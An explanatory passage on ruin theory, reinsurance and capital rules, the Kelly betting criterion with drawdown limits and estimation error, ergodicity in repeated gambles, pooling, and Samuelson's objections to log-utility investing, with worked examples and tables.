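The insurer may also be wrong about the claim rate. *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (2026) treats the rate as a random quantity, fixed from the start but unknown. Ruin is certain at any rate for which expected claims equal or exceed the premium. Suppose an insurer sets its premium at 1.2 per unit of time because it believes that one claim of average size 1 will arrive per unit of time, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 1.25. Its ruin probability is then at least 5%, however large its reserve. The model does not allow the insurer to change its premium, whereas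 a real insurer would raise it after noticing the losses, and a larger reserve would give it more time to notice them.

### Reinsurance and capital requirements

An insurer can pay another company, a reinsurer, to take over part of its claims. In proportional reinsurance, or quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of every claim and the same share of the premiums. If the reinsurer takes half, the insurer has halved its stake, which is equivalent to doubling its reserve. With a reserve of 50, this reduces the ruin probability from 0.0002 to 0.00000005 for exponential claims, but only from 0.14 to 0.07 for Pareto claims.

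Excess-of-loss reinsurance caps what an insurer pays on each claim. Suppose the insurer with Pareto claims pays at most 10 on any claim, and the reinsurer pays the rest and charges twice its expected cost. This expensive cover reduces the insurer's expected profit per claim from 0.2 to about 0.11. But the insurer's payment per claim now has a maximum, so an adjustment coefficient exists and is about 0.064. Provided that the reinsurer can pay, Lundberg's inequality then implies that the ruin probability is at most 4% with a reserve of 50 and 0.2% with a reserve of 100, compared with 14% and 7% without reinsurance.

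Some reinsurance contracts cover the largest claims of a period instead of everything above a fixed amount. *Finite-time ruin probabilities under large-claim reinsurance treaties for heavy-tailed claim sizes* (2019) compares two of these for Pareto claims. Under one, the reinsurer pays the few largest claims in full. Under the other, known as ECOMOR, it pays only the part of each that exceeds the next largest claim after those few. The first always gave the lower ruin probability, as expected, since the reinsurer pays more.

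Reinsurance costs money, so an insurer can't aim only to minimize its probability of ruin. *Ruin probability of a discrete-time risk process with proportional reinsurance and investment* (2013) finds that this probability is lowest when the insurer keeps as little of its business as possible, which would leave it with hardly any income. The paper recommends choosing an acceptable ruin probability and then calculating how much business to keep.

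Regulators take a similar approach to capital. They may require an insurer to hold enough to stay solvent over a given period with a very high probability, such as 99% (Chen, 2026, *M8 Ruin Models*). An insurer that only just meets a one-year 99% requirement every year has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years. The 99% is also calculated from a model of the claims, so it is no more reliable than the estimated tail.

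Firms often calculate capital from Value-at-Risk, the loss they have only a small probability of exceeding by the end of a period. *Value-at-Risk substitute for non-ruin capital is fallacious and redundant* (2020) rejects it as a replacement for capital based on the probability of ruin. Value-at-Risk measures losses only at the end of the period, but an insurer that runs out of money in June is ruined even if premiums due by December would have restored its surplus. Value-at-Risk also doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold, which can be enormous with Pareto claims.

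Insurers also invest their reserves. Pham considers an insurer that has light-tailed claims, can invest in stocks, and wants to minimize its probability of ruin. For large reserves, a nearly optimal strategy is to hold a fixed sum in stocks, however rich the insurer becomes. Pham explains this surprising result by noting that minimizing ruin is an extremely conservative criterion. An investor who wants wealth to grow would put more into stocks as wealth increased.

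### What a safety margin can protect against

If no single claim can exceed some maximum $M$, a simple bound on the ruin probability follows from the equation for $R$:

$$\psi(u) \le (1+\theta)^{-u/M} .$$

The bound holds for any distribution of claims up to $M$, so the insurer needs to know only $M$ and the loading. With a loading of 20%, the upper bound on the ruin probability is about 83% for a reserve of one maximum claim, 16% for 10, 1% for 25 and 0.01% for 50.

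For a learning agent, the claims are the losses from its actions, and the reserve is the amount it can lose before it has to stop. An exponent like $R$ also appears in the theory of bandits with a limited budget. The agent's probability of ruin falls exponentially with its reserve only if each loss is small compared with the reserve and the agent gains on average while it learns. If one action can wipe out the entire reserve, ruling out that action or limiting its possible loss protects the agent more than doubling the reserve would. Either step requires knowing $M$ in advance. An agent that tries to infer $M$ from experience is in the same position as the insurer with 1,000 modest claims on record, whose next claim may be larger than all of them combined.

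## The Kelly criterion and the cost of betting too much

Unlike an insurer, a gambler can choose every stake, and small fixed stakes keep the probability of ruin low for a player with an edge. But a player who still bets 1 dollar after reaching 1,000 is using very little of that money. The player can instead stake a fixed fraction of current wealth, so that the stake rises after a win and falls after a loss. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out which fraction makes wealth grow fastest.

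Suppose the player wins an even-money bet with probability $p$, loses it with probability $q = 1-p$, and stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, so the growth rate is

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + q\ln(1-f).$$

The slope of this curve is $p/(1+f) - q/(1-f)$. It falls steadily as $f$ rises and reaches zero where $p(1-f) = q(1+f)$, which gives the Kelly fraction

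$$f^* = p - q = 2p - 1 .$$

For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 20%. A player with 100 dollars stakes 20 on the first toss, then 24 after a win or 16 after a loss. If the probability of heads is one half or less, the best stake is zero.

If a win pays $b$ units for each unit staked, the same calculation gives

$$f^* = \frac{bp - q}{b} = p - \frac{q}{b} .$$

The Kelly fraction is therefore always smaller than the chance of winning, as *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. The mathematician Edward Thorp was the first to use the method in practice, at blackjack. His *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) also covers bets that lose $a$ units for each unit staked, for which $f^* = (bp - aq)/(ab)$. The coin that adds 50% or takes away 40% has $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.4$, so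 its Kelly fraction is 25%. In the long run, a player's wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss if they bet everything on this coin and grows by about 0.6% per toss if they bet a quarter.

### The growth curve

The table shows what different stakes on the 60% coin do to a starting wealth of 100 dollars.

| Stake | Average gain per toss | Growth rate per toss | Median wealth after 100 tosses | Average wealth after 100 tosses |
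|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% | 240 | 270 |
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 749 | 5,050 |
| 30% | 6% | 1.5% | 437 | 33,930 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 78 | 219,976 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.4% | 3 | 1,378,061 |

All these bets are favourable, and average wealth keeps rising with the stake, but the growth rate peaks at a stake of 20% and falls to zero at about 39%. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by $(1+f)(1-f) = 1 - f^2$, so each such pair loses the player a fraction $f^2$ of their wealth. Doubling the stake quadruples this loss but only doubles the gain from having more heads than tails. For small edges, the gain and loss cancel at about twice the Kelly fraction.

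Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage had noticed this critical fraction while working on their theory of gambling. With probability one, wealth grows without limit if a player stakes less than this fraction and sinks towards zero if the player stakes more. If the player stakes exactly this fraction, wealth swings ever more widely in both directions. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, conclude that staking more than the Kelly fraction is never advisable, because both growth and safety decline beyond it.

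A player who wanted the highest average wealth would stake everything on every bet. In *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, Ferguson considers a player who does this once a day for 20 days, with a two-thirds chance of winning each bet. The player ends with an average of 315 times the starting money, but has a 99.97% chance of going broke.

### What information is worth

Kelly worked at Bell Labs and was trying to give a practical meaning to Claude Shannon's measure of information. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that delivers the results of baseball games before the bookmakers stop taking bets. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money, but the wire is noisy. If its message is right 60% of the time, betting on it is equivalent to betting on the 60% coin. Kelly showed that the maximum growth rate, measured in doublings per game, equals the rate at which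 the wire transmits information, measured in bits per game. For this wire both are 0.029, and 0.029 doublings per game is the 2.0% growth in the table.

The result also holds for events with many outcomes. Shannon measured the uncertainty about an outcome $X$ by its entropy, $H(X) = -\sum p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. Let $H(X|Y)$ be the average uncertainty that remains after the gambler has received a message $Y$. If the odds are fair, so that a winning dollar returns one divided by the outcome's probability, then

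$$G_{\max} = H(X) - H(X|Y).$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the message and the outcome. To achieve this growth, the gambler ignores the posted odds and divides all the money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities given the message. With the noisy wire, the gambler bets 60% on one team and 40% on the other, which at even money has the same result as betting 20% on the first.

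If the posted odds are wrong but the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler's money grows faster than at fair odds, and the message still raises the growth rate by exactly its mutual information with the outcome. A bookmaker's cut complicates the formulas. The gambler then holds some money back and may bet on outcomes that lose money on average, because those bets pay out when the others fail.

Kelly's result implies that a gambler who wants maximum growth should pay at most a fraction $1 - 2^{-I}$ of current wealth to learn $I$ bits about the outcome before each bet. This limit is 0.02% of wealth for a message that is right 51% of the time, 2.0% for one that is right 60% of the time, 7.9% at 70%, and 50% for a perfect message. For small edges, the value of the message is proportional to the square of the edge.

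The Kelly growth rate also determines how fast a gambler can learn whether there is an edge. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying one's money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so a player who manages it has fairly good evidence that the game is not fair. At full Kelly growth, this takes about 150 tosses of a 60% coin or about 15,000 tosses of a 51% coin. Someone who only watches needs about as many tosses to get equally strong evidence. A gambler who waits for that evidence before betting therefore misses the chance to multiply their money by about 20, whatever the size of the edge. *The optimal betting wealth growth rate* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) calculates the best growth a gambler can achieve when betting against a whole family of hypotheses instead of just one. This can be lower than the growth against whichever member of the family is closest to the truth.

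### How long the long run is

Kelly had shown that a gambler using his strategy eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. Five years later, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* allowed the rival to use any strategy, including one that changes with the results so far. If the rival keeps departing from Kelly's strategy by enough, the ratio of the Kelly player's wealth to the rival's grows without limit, with probability one. Breiman also proved that the Kelly player reaches large targets soonest on average. A rival may reach a particular target a few bets sooner, but the average saving has a maximum that does not depend on the target.

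These results hold in the limit, which can take a very large number of bets to approach. Thorp compares players who bet on the same tosses of a coin that wins 51% of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, the Kelly player has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 1% or 3%, and the Kelly player still has a 16% chance of having less than at the start. It takes around a million tosses to make the Kelly player's lead nearly certain.

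Kelly assumed only that the gambler reinvests his winnings, not that he values money by its logarithm. Kelly wrote that if the gambler's wife allowed him to bet a dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. The strategy is not best for every investor just because it eventually gets ahead of other strategies, as the economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades.

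### Drawdowns and half Kelly

The approximation for gambler's ruin also gives the chance of a large fall in wealth along the way. Suppose a player stakes $c$ times the Kelly fraction, and that each bet changes wealth only slightly. The growth rate is then about $c(2-c)$ times the maximum. For the logarithm of wealth, twice the drift divided by the variance comes to $2/c - 1$. The distance down to a fraction $x$ of the starting wealth is $\ln(1/x)$, and so

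$$P(\text{wealth ever falls to a fraction } x \text{ of the start}) \approx x^{\,2/c - 1} .$$

At full Kelly this probability is simply $x$, and at half Kelly it is $x^3$.

| Stake, as a multiple of Kelly | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever falling to half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
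| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Compared with full Kelly, betting half Kelly reduces growth by a quarter and makes losing half the money four times less likely. Betting one and a half times Kelly gives the same growth as half Kelly but makes that loss over six times as likely as at half Kelly. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors he knew strongly preferred something close to half Kelly.

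The approximation fails when a single bet can cause a large loss. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) gives the example of an investment that gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% otherwise. The usual formulas, which use only the mean and the variance, recommend investing more than 100% of wealth. If the investor caps the fraction at 100%, their wealth shrinks by about 1.7% per round, whereas it grows by 4% at the true optimum of 67%. In another example, a player wins an even-money bet 99% of the time, so the Kelly fraction is 98%. Over 252 bets, this player has a 92% chance of losing at least once, and each loss takes 98% of their wealth.

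### Betting on an estimated edge

So far we have assumed that the player knows $p$. A player who believes $p$ is 60% when it is really 55% will stake 20%, which gives growth just below zero. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives an approximation for even-money bets with a true winning probability of $0.5 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. A player who stakes a fraction $a$ grows at about $2a\delta - a^2/2$ per bet. Someone who believes the probability is $0.5 + \delta'$ will stake $2\delta'$, and by this formula their growth is positive only if $\delta'$ is less than $2\delta$. Overestimating the edge by a factor of two therefore removes all the growth, while underestimating it by half removes only a quarter of the maximum growth.

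Random errors in an estimate also lead to overbetting, even if they are as often too low as too high. The player stakes most when the estimate is highest, and the highest estimates tend to be overestimates. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the best correction:

$$c^* = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $s^2$ measures the typical size of true edges and $\tau^2$ the typical size of the errors. If the two are equal, the player should bet half Kelly, and full Kelly gives no growth at all on average. This correction is the same as the usual Bayesian one, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards its prior average. A player who has already corrected the estimate in this way should bet full Kelly on the result, as far as growth is concerned.

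Ferguson's notes treat an unknown coin in the same way. The player should stake a fraction $2\bar p - 1$ of their wealth, where $\bar p$ is the average of the possible values of $p$, weighted by their current probabilities. If all values of $p$ are equally likely at first, the player stakes nothing on the first toss. If that toss wins, $\bar p$ rises to two thirds and the player stakes a third on the next one. The bet is this large after a single win because a player who starts with this prior considers very favourable coins quite likely.

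Only the average of $p$ matters for the growth rate of the next bet, but uncertainty around that average affects the risk. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. The Kelly stake on heads is 20% of wealth, the same as for a coin known to have a 60% chance. If the player never revises the estimate, there is a 50% chance that betting this stake repeatedly will eventually shrink their wealth towards zero. A player who revises it will cut the stake as losses accumulate. In Ferguson's model, the player can learn without betting, because they see every toss whatever the stake. A learning agent that sees only the results of its own actions may have to risk losses to learn.

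Thorp gives practical reasons to expect overestimates. Investors often find a system by searching past data, competitors then copy it, and the rules of markets and games change. He used conservative estimates in sports betting. In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) obtained the highest returns from a method that allowed for errors in the estimated probabilities and bet much less than standard Kelly.

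Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment that Mohnish Pabrai expected to at least double with probability 80%, break even with probability 19% and lose everything with probability 1%. The Kelly fraction for those numbers is 97.5% of wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. Nobody can estimate a 1% chance of total loss with much confidence, and an error in that estimate matters far more when 97.5% of wealth is invested than when 10% is.

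In *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017) argue, by contrast, that the Kelly rule can bet too little. If the assumed distribution puts no upper limit on losses, any positive stake might lose more than the player has, so the rule can recommend no bet. A finite sample from the same distribution contains no such losses, and the rule may then recommend a large bet. Hsieh and colleagues regard the refused bets as missed opportunities. But a sample can lack large losses that are still possible, as it did for the insurer who fitted an exponential distribution to 1,000 modest claims. The larger bet is justified only if the missing losses are impossible, or if someone else will pay them.

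### Kelly betting with a limit on drawdown

Cutting every bet by the same proportion is a crude way to limit risk when a player has several bets to choose from. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, instead maximise the growth rate while keeping the probability of ever falling below a fraction $\alpha$ of the starting wealth under a chosen limit $\beta$. That probability is hard to calculate directly, so they replace it with a condition on a single round of betting. If $Z$ is the factor by which one round multiplies wealth, they require

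$$\mathbb{E}\left[Z^{-\lambda}\right] \le 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln \alpha} .$$

The limit then follows from Lundberg's argument, with the logarithm of wealth in place of the insurer's surplus and $\lambda$ in place of the adjustment coefficient. The condition also makes the problem convex, so standard software can find the best bets.

With a 10% limit on the chance of ever falling below 70% of the starting wealth, $\lambda$ is 6.46. The same condition also limits the chance of ever falling below half the starting wealth to about 1%. For the 60% coin, it reduces the stake from 20% of wealth to about 5.4% and the growth rate from 2.0% to 0.9% per toss.

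Busseti and colleagues tested the method on a simulated choice among 19 risky bets. With full Kelly, wealth grew by 6.2% per round but fell below 70% of its starting value in about 40% of the simulations. With the constrained bets, it grew by 4.3% and fell below that level in 7.3% of the simulations. Relaxing $\lambda$ until the measured risk of such a fall was about 10% raised growth to 4.7%, compared with around 3.5% for a fractional Kelly bet with the same risk. The advantage came from choosing a different mix of bets, so it disappears when there is only a single two-outcome bet, where the constrained solution is itself a fractional Kelly bet. In a second simulation, with continuous returns, fractional Kelly did about as well as the constrained method.

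*Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2026) studies races in which exactly one outcome wins and the bookmaker takes a cut. It proves that the risk limit changes how much the player bets on each outcome but not which outcomes they back.

### Sixty-one players and a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people bet when they know the odds. They gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for 30 minutes. Most of the players were finance and economics students or young finance professionals. The instructions stated in bold that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. Players could bet any amount they had on heads or tails and would keep what they had at the end, up to a cap of $250. They learned the size of the cap only when a bet could take them to it.

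Seventeen players, or 28%, went bust, which Haghani and Dewey defined as finishing with less than $2. Only 21% reached the cap, counting everyone who finished with at least $200. A third of the players finished with less than they started with. The average payout was $91.

The players staked an average of 15% of their money, a little below the Kelly fraction, but their stakes varied wildly. Eighteen players bet everything on a single toss, some of them on tails. Others doubled their stakes after losses. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, although most of those who answered a later question said they believed the coin favoured heads. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those also did poorly.

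In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who always staked between 10% and 20% on heads reached the cap 95% of the time, and those who staked 5% or 40% did so about 70% of the time. A 40% stake can do this well despite its negative growth rate because a short lucky run is enough to reach the cap. Comparing the real players with the 95% figure makes their betting look worse than it was, because that figure applies to a game of about 300 tosses, which the time limit allowed, and they averaged only 119. A Kelly player would reach the cap within 119 tosses only about two thirds of the time. Some real players made few tosses because they had already gone bust or reached the cap, but slow play probably explains part of the gap, though not the bankruptcies.

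### Kelly betting and the absorbing barrier

A player who always stakes a fixed fraction below 100% never reaches exactly zero. Kelly betting controls how wealth declines, but it does not remove an absorbing barrier above zero. In Haghani and Dewey's game, the smallest bet was 1 cent, so a player with 4 cents could no longer stake 20%. The drawdown formula gives a full Kelly player who starts with 25 dollars only a 0.16% chance of ever falling that far. But if the game stopped at a tenth of the starting wealth, the same player would have about a 10% chance of ruin.

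One remedy is to stake a fraction of only the money above the barrier. A player with 100 dollars who must never fall to 10 would then stake 20% of 90, or 18 dollars, and would never reach the barrier. This works because the player decides in advance how much each bet can lose. Kelly listed the ability to vary the amount at risk and the ability to reinvest profits as essential requirements of the theory. The delivery robot on the direct route cannot limit its risk to a fraction of itself. If every route carries some chance of destroying it, every route has a growth rate of minus infinity and the Kelly criterion cannot rank them.

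## Time averages and ensemble averages in repeated gambles

A repeated gamble can be averaged in two ways. The ensemble average is the mean over many parallel copies of the gamble at one moment, and with infinitely many copies it is the expected value. The time average is the mean along a single copy over a long period. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant over time and its time average converges to that value with probability one, and non-ergodic otherwise.

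Suppose a player with unlimited credit bets 1 dollar on each toss of the 60% coin. The gain per toss is ergodic, because it averages about 0.20 dollars both across a million players tossing once and across a million tosses by one player. But the player's wealth is non-ergodic, because its expected value rises with every toss.

With a fair coin, expected wealth stays constant, but wealth is still non-ergodic. *A recipe for irreproducible results* (Peters and Werner, 2017) shows how misleading a single path can be here. By its formulas, a player's average wealth over the first 10,000 tosses typically lies about 58 dollars above or below the starting amount, yet one more toss typically changes that average by less than a cent. Someone watching one player would think the average had settled, even though other players' averages would be different.

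### One hundred tosses

Peters and Gell-Mann applied the distinction between time and ensemble averages to a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. If the player stakes everything on every toss, the expected wealth after 100 tosses is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131 times the starting wealth. The median player gets 50 heads and 50 tails and ends with $(1.5 \times 0.6)^{50} = 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005 times the starting wealth. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and about 14% of players get that many.

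The percentage change per toss is ergodic, so it averages +5% along a single path as well as across many players. But successive percentage changes multiply, so their average does not give the growth of a player's wealth.

A few very lucky players account for most of the expected value. Half of it comes from the roughly 1 player in 160,000 who throws at least 72 heads in 100 tosses. A player with exactly 72 heads ends with 2.9 million times the starting money.

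Collins, in *Ergodicity economics a primer*, simulated 10,000 players who started with 100 dollars each. After 100 tosses their average wealth was 16,697 dollars and their median wealth was 52 cents. The richest player had 117 million dollars, 70% of all the money. Reaching that amount takes 71 heads, and the chance that anyone in a group of 10,000 throws at least that many is about 15%. Without this player, the average would have been about 5,000 dollars.

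Collins then ran the simulation for 1,000 tosses. Average wealth peaked at around toss 400 and had fallen to 24 dollars by the end, when the expected value was about $10^{23}$ dollars. Once one player holds most of the money, the group's average depends on that player's tosses, and it shrinks just as any single player's wealth does.

Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, prove that in any finite group whose members keep their own money, average wealth follows the expected value at first, but its growth rate later falls to that of a single player. A larger group delays this fall, but the size needed grows exponentially with the length of the delay. For this coin, delaying the fall by another 24 tosses requires roughly ten times as many players.

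### Staking part of one's wealth

A player's wealth grows fastest in the long run if they stake 25% of it on each toss, which is the Kelly fraction for this coin. Staking more raises their average wealth but lowers their median wealth.

| Stake | Long-run change per toss | Median wealth after 100 tosses (multiple of the start) | Average wealth after 100 tosses (multiple of the start) | Players ahead after 100 tosses |
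|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.6% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 12 | 46% |
| 75% | −1.9% | 0.15 | 40 | 31% |
| 100% | −5.1% | 0.005 | 131 | 14% |

When Collins repeated the simulation with the 25% stake, 95% of the players were ahead after 1,000 tosses, and the median player had almost 50,000 dollars. The average is still well above the median, so wealth is non-ergodic here as well. Non-ergodicity means that the expected value overstates what a typical player gets, but that player can still make money. At high stakes, the difference is large enough that the typical player loses money even though the expected value grows.

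### Ergodicity transformations

An ergodicity transformation is an increasing function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, meaning that their average over players equals their average over time. For gambles that multiply wealth, the function is the logarithm. When a player stakes everything, a head raises the logarithm by one fixed amount and a tail lowers it by another, whether the player has 1 dollar or 1 million. The average change over many players on one toss is therefore the same as the average change for one player over many tosses, −0.053, so the expected change in the logarithm does describe what happens to a single player in the long run.

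For gambles that add or subtract fixed sums, changes in wealth are already ergodic, so the transformation is the identity, which leaves wealth as it is. Peters and Gell-Mann compare the two cases using the same coin. Suppose a player starts with 100 dollars and each toss adds 50 dollars or takes away 40, however much the player has. If the player can go into debt, the chance of being ahead after 100 tosses is 86%, compared with 14% when the same coin adds 50% or takes away 40%. The first toss is identical in the two games, so the difference comes entirely from how the gamble repeats, and the payoffs of one toss are not enough to determine the time average.

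Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend the idea to other processes that change continuously and at random. If wealth $x$ fluctuates with a typical size $b(x)$, the slope of the transformation $v$ must be

$$v'(x) = \frac{\beta}{b(x)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The transformation is then flat where fluctuations are large and steep where they are small, which makes the fluctuations in $v$ equally large at every level of wealth. If $b$ is constant, $v$ is a straight line, and if $b$ is proportional to wealth, $v$ is the logarithm. Fluctuations proportional to the square root of wealth lie between these cases and give a square-root transformation. Some processes have no such transformation, because the drift of $v$ must also be the same at every level of wealth. (Economists dispute whether any of this should replace expected utility.)

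An ergodicity transformation does not protect a player from ruin. A player who wins 50 dollars or loses 40 on each toss gains 5 dollars per toss on average, both over time and across players. But if the player starts with 100 dollars and has to stop when the money is gone, the chance of going broke is more than one half.

### Decline and absorption

Writers on ergodicity often call two different problems "non-ergodic". Baumann and colleagues discuss both the coin gamble and the delivery robot that takes the direct route, which they describe as a variation on Russian roulette. The coin player's wealth shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, whereas a single trip can end the robot's deliveries permanently.

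The coin player can recover even after falling from 100 dollars to 52 cents. If they start staking a quarter of their wealth on each toss, they will be back at 100 dollars after about 850 tosses on average, provided someone accepts such small bets.

Suppose someone offers a player 1 million dollars for each pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin every time. If six people play once, five of them survive on average. If one person plays six times, the chance of surviving is only 33%. The coin player could avoid long-run losses by cutting the stake to a quarter, but the roulette player can't stake only part of their life, and cutting the prize to 250,000 dollars doesn't reduce the danger. The roulette player can reduce it only by pulling the trigger less often or finding a gun with more chambers. Playing less often limits the coin player's losses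 but doesn't prevent them, since the median player who stops after 10 tosses at full stakes has still lost 41% of their money.

Comparing the two averages is also a poor way to detect absorption. Baumann and colleagues include absorbing states among the causes of non-ergodicity, but they also define a weaker property, asymptotic ergodicity, which requires only that the averages agree in the long run. The robot on the direct route satisfies this definition because its ruin is certain. Someone eventually destroys every copy, so the average reward over all copies and the average along each path both fall to zero.

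If ruin is possible but not certain, the averages differ even in the long run. The player with 3 dollars and the 60% coin has a 30% chance of going broke and otherwise plays forever. The time average is zero for players who go broke and 0.20 dollars per toss for the rest. The ensemble average settles at about 0.14 dollars per toss, which is not the long-run time average of any player. Peters and Werner use the term strong ergodicity breaking for processes whose possible states fall into separate regions that cannot be reached from one another. Here all players start in the same region, and whether they enter one they cannot leave depends on chance.

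Biologists face the same distinction when they use long-run growth rates to measure fitness. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* starts with a model in which good and bad years multiply a population by different factors, so the population can shrink for ever without dying out. It compares this with models that have the same average behaviour but allow only whole numbers of organisms, so the population can die out. Money also has a smallest unit, so a gambler's decline can also end in ruin.

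### Pooling among players

Players can also reduce the fluctuations by sharing. Suppose two people each toss their own 1.5/0.6 coin, then pool their money and split it equally before the next toss. If one throws heads and the other tails, each ends up with 1.05 times what they had, instead of one having 1.5 times and the other 0.6. Peters, in *For to withhold is to perish*, calculates that this reduces the long-run loss from about 5% per toss to 0.2%. With three players the group grows by a little over 1.5% per toss, and a very large group approaches 5%, the growth rate of the expected value, which sharing does not change.

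Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, give a general formula for continuous multiplicative growth. If the expected value grows at the rate $\mu$, the fluctuations have variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time, and $N$ members share equally, each member's wealth grows in the long run at the rate

$$g_N = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2N}.$$

The formula applies when the members' outcomes are independent. If the outcomes of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the factor $1/N$ becomes $(1 + (N-1)\rho)/N$, which never falls below $\rho$ however many people join. With a correlation of 0.5, an infinitely large group grows only as fast as a sharing pair whose outcomes are independent. If everyone depends on the same toss, the correlation is 1 and sharing does not increase growth at all.

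The players have to share after every round. Collins's 10,000 players kept their winnings and their average wealth collapsed, whereas three players who share can expect their wealth to grow forever. But sharing is hard to sustain. If two players start with 100 dollars each and one flips heads while the other flips tails, the winner has 150 dollars and must give the loser 45. Peters and Adamou point out that the winner could increase expected wealth by leaving at that moment.

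A player who leaves can also stake less. The wealth of someone who plays alone and stakes a quarter of it grows by 0.6% per toss, which is better than either member of a pair that stakes everything. Sharing still helps at lower stakes. If the two share and each stakes half, their wealth grows by 1.2% per toss, about twice the best rate either could achieve alone.

Pooling can protect against absorption when the reserve is money. Suppose three players each have 3 dollars and bet 1 dollar at a time on the 60% coin. Alone, each has a 30% chance of going broke. If they combine their 9 dollars and take turns betting, the chance of losing the whole pot is $(2/3)^9$, or 2.6%. If they all bet on the same toss instead, the pot gains or loses 3 dollars at a time, and the chance of losing it all is 30% again.

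In Russian roulette, players who share the prize money still each face a one in six chance of death on every pull. For the delivery robot, whether pooling helps depends on whether one is considering the ruin of a single robot or of its owner. An owner with a large fleet can replace lost robots out of the earnings of the survivors. The direct route is then better per trip than the safe one if a new robot costs less than about 900 points, because the extra reward exceeds the expected cost of replacement at a 1% chance of loss. This works only if the losses are largely independent, since an event that destroys the whole fleet leaves no robots to earn the money for replacements.

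## The dispute over growth rates and expected utility

Expected utility theory ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of how much a person values each outcome. People may value money differently, and someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before is risk averse. A person who maximises the growth rate when returns multiply bets as if the value of money to them were its logarithm. For more than fifty years, economists, mathematicians and physicists have argued over whether everyone has a reason to bet that way. They agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about how people choose and what advice to give them.

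### Samuelson's three investors

Paul Samuelson accepted Breiman's theorems. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), written in words of one syllable, he granted that someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat him in a long enough game, but he denied that this gave him a reason to copy that person if his own tastes for risk were different.

Samuelson later illustrated the point in letters to William Ziemba, who set out the example in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing* (2016). In each round, a dollar in stock becomes 4 dollars or 25 cents with equal probability, and a dollar in cash stays a dollar. Harriet values wealth $w$ at $-1/w$, Dick at $\ln w$ and Tom at $\sqrt{w}$. Relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, is 2 for Harriet, 1 for Dick, 0.5 for Tom and 0 for someone who values money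 linearly. To maximise expected utility, Harriet keeps two ninths of her money in stock, Dick keeps half and Tom keeps all of it.

The table shows what ten rounds of each policy are worth to each investor. A value of 2.9 means the investor would be as happy to play the ten rounds as to have their starting money multiplied by 2.9 for certain.

| Share in stock | Worth to Harriet | Worth to Dick | Worth to Tom |
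|---|---|---|---|
| Two ninths (Harriet's choice) | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Half (Dick's choice) | 1.0 | 9.3 | 30 |
| All (Tom's choice) | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 87 |

Dick follows the Kelly criterion and finishes ahead of Harriet 62% of the time after 10 rounds and 96% of the time after 100. But to Harriet, his policy is worth no more than holding cash. For her and for Tom, each round of following it is as bad as losing 10% of their money. These losses compound, so Dick's policy becomes worse for them the longer they play. Dick's theorem is about how often he is ahead, but Harriet and Tom also care about how far ahead or behind they are.

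Few people can have Harriet's preferences over the range of wealth that long games produce. After 100 rounds, Dick's median wealth is about 5 billion times what he started with, yet Harriet considers his policy no better than keeping the starting wealth. More than half of the expected disutility she assigns to it comes from outcomes with a combined probability below one in a billion. Samuelson's mathematics is still correct for her utility function.

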